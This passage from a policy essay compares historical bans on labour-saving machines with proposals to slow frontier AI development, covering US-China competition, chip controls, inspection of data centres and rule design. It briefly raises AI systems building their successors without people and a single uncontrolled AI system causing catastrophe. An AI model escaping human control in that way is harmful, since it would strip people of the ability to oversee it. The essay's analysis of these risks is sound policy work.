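Moonshot's forecast that its major releases could come half as often suggests that chip controls have some effect. But Chinese developers are learning to use less computing, and China is building its own chip industry. The controls probably delay Chinese AI by months or years, and the delay is likely to shrink as algorithms improve.

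Chinese companies also train their models partly on the answers of American models. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and some of the American lead would survive. This effect would shrink as the Chinese companies caught up.

The remaining reply is a joint agreement. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The two governments have so far agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but not to limit development.

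The ribbon towns show why such a deal would be difficult. The more the machine saved, the more a town could gain by cheating, and the other towns could respond only if they detected the cheating. Inspectors could find large data centers more easily than looms, but they would have much more trouble telling whether the chips inside were being used to serve customers or to secretly improve the next model.

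The strength of the objection also depends on whether the winner could control what it built. If good choices can make the risks very small, as Amodei believes, it matters a great deal that careful developers build it first. If nobody yet knows how to control such a system, being first matters much less, and Grace's suggestion not to build it makes more sense. The history of job-protecting bans can't settle this question, which depends on facts about AI.

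### Where the comparison with older machines fails

Looms don't help people design better looms, but AI already writes much of the code used to build new AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses the possibility that systems will eventually build their successors without people. A delay of the same length could therefore matter much more for AI. Suppose two developers' models both double in capability every six months. If one developer stops for three months, its models fall to 71 percent of the other's level. If capability doubles every month instead, the same stop leaves them at one eighth.

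In the past, late adopters often caught up. Basel got the ribbon loom about sixty years after the Dutch and took over much of their market. A country that fell behind on AI that improves itself might not be able to catch up, which makes the China objection stronger than the history suggests. But the waiting period is designed to slow that self-improvement, so a short delay at the right moment could achieve more than any short delay did with older machines.

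The proposed delays are also much shorter than those in the historical record. Historians can detect that the gig mill stayed out of Wiltshire for perhaps fifteen years, but they could not have detected a delay of three months, so the record offers almost no direct evidence about delays this short. It does show that getting around a ban takes time. Basel's weavers took nine years to carry their looms to Prussia after the city banned the export of looms, so a rule that people eventually evade may still work for one season. People get around software bans faster, though. Italian programmers seem to have found ways around the ChatGPT block in about two days.

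A partly effective rule is also less useful against some AI risks than it is for protecting jobs. A ban that saves half the jobs it was meant to protect achieves half its aim. But if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, one developer that ignored the rule might be enough to defeat it. Less extreme dangers, such as cyberattacks, are closer to the jobs case, because every careful developer reduces the total harm.

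Job-protecting bans also had defenders who knew their own work was at stake, such as gas station attendants and dockers, and many of them had a union. Everyone gains a little from safer AI, but according to Mokyr, people who each gain a little rarely organize. Rules that slow AI may therefore be easier to repeal than New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline, unless unions adopt them as a way to protect jobs.

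Finally, delay can cause deaths, as the robotaxi case shows. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a serious effort at restraint, but warns that a particular restriction can come to do more harm than good even while the risk from badly aligned AI remains significant.

### What kind of rule is most likely to work?

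Rules have held best when they applied to companies that were few, visible and unable to leave. A rule for the handful of developers with large data centers meets those conditions for now, but a ban on using chatbots does not. American control over chip exports also makes it hard for those developers to move. We can be fairly confident that the US government could make its own leading companies wait a few months.

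Inspection matters too. The London coopers' guild had too few inspectors to watch a large city. Evaluators who work full time inside five or ten AI companies would see far more, as long as the companies can't choose the evaluators or limit what they see.

A rule should also change on a schedule or after a review, as the limits on computers in India's banks did. Such a rule is less likely to outlast its purpose and gives companies less reason to leave than a permanent ban would. The evidence is only moderate, since it comes from a few negotiated cases in which the employers had little competition.

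A delay must also produce something. The West Coast dockworkers got pensions and job security when they let the machines in, while Kerala's husk beaters got a few more years of work and little else. A waiting period for AI helps only if companies use it to test and fix their models, and a rule could require them to show that they did. After that, Amodei would block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities, while Lifland prefers a cap on the computing that companies use for AI research, which requires fewer judgments about what is safe. India's limit on machinery spending suggests that companies would stay just under such a cap and look for ways to do more research with the same computing.

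Confidence in rules that need to last for years should be much lower. One country probably couldn't maintain them without losing its lead, and the ribbon loom bans pushed work to places that refused to join. An agreement between the United States and China could change this, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons gives some reason for hope. But no government has tried to limit something that so many companies and armies want and that gets cheaper to build every year.
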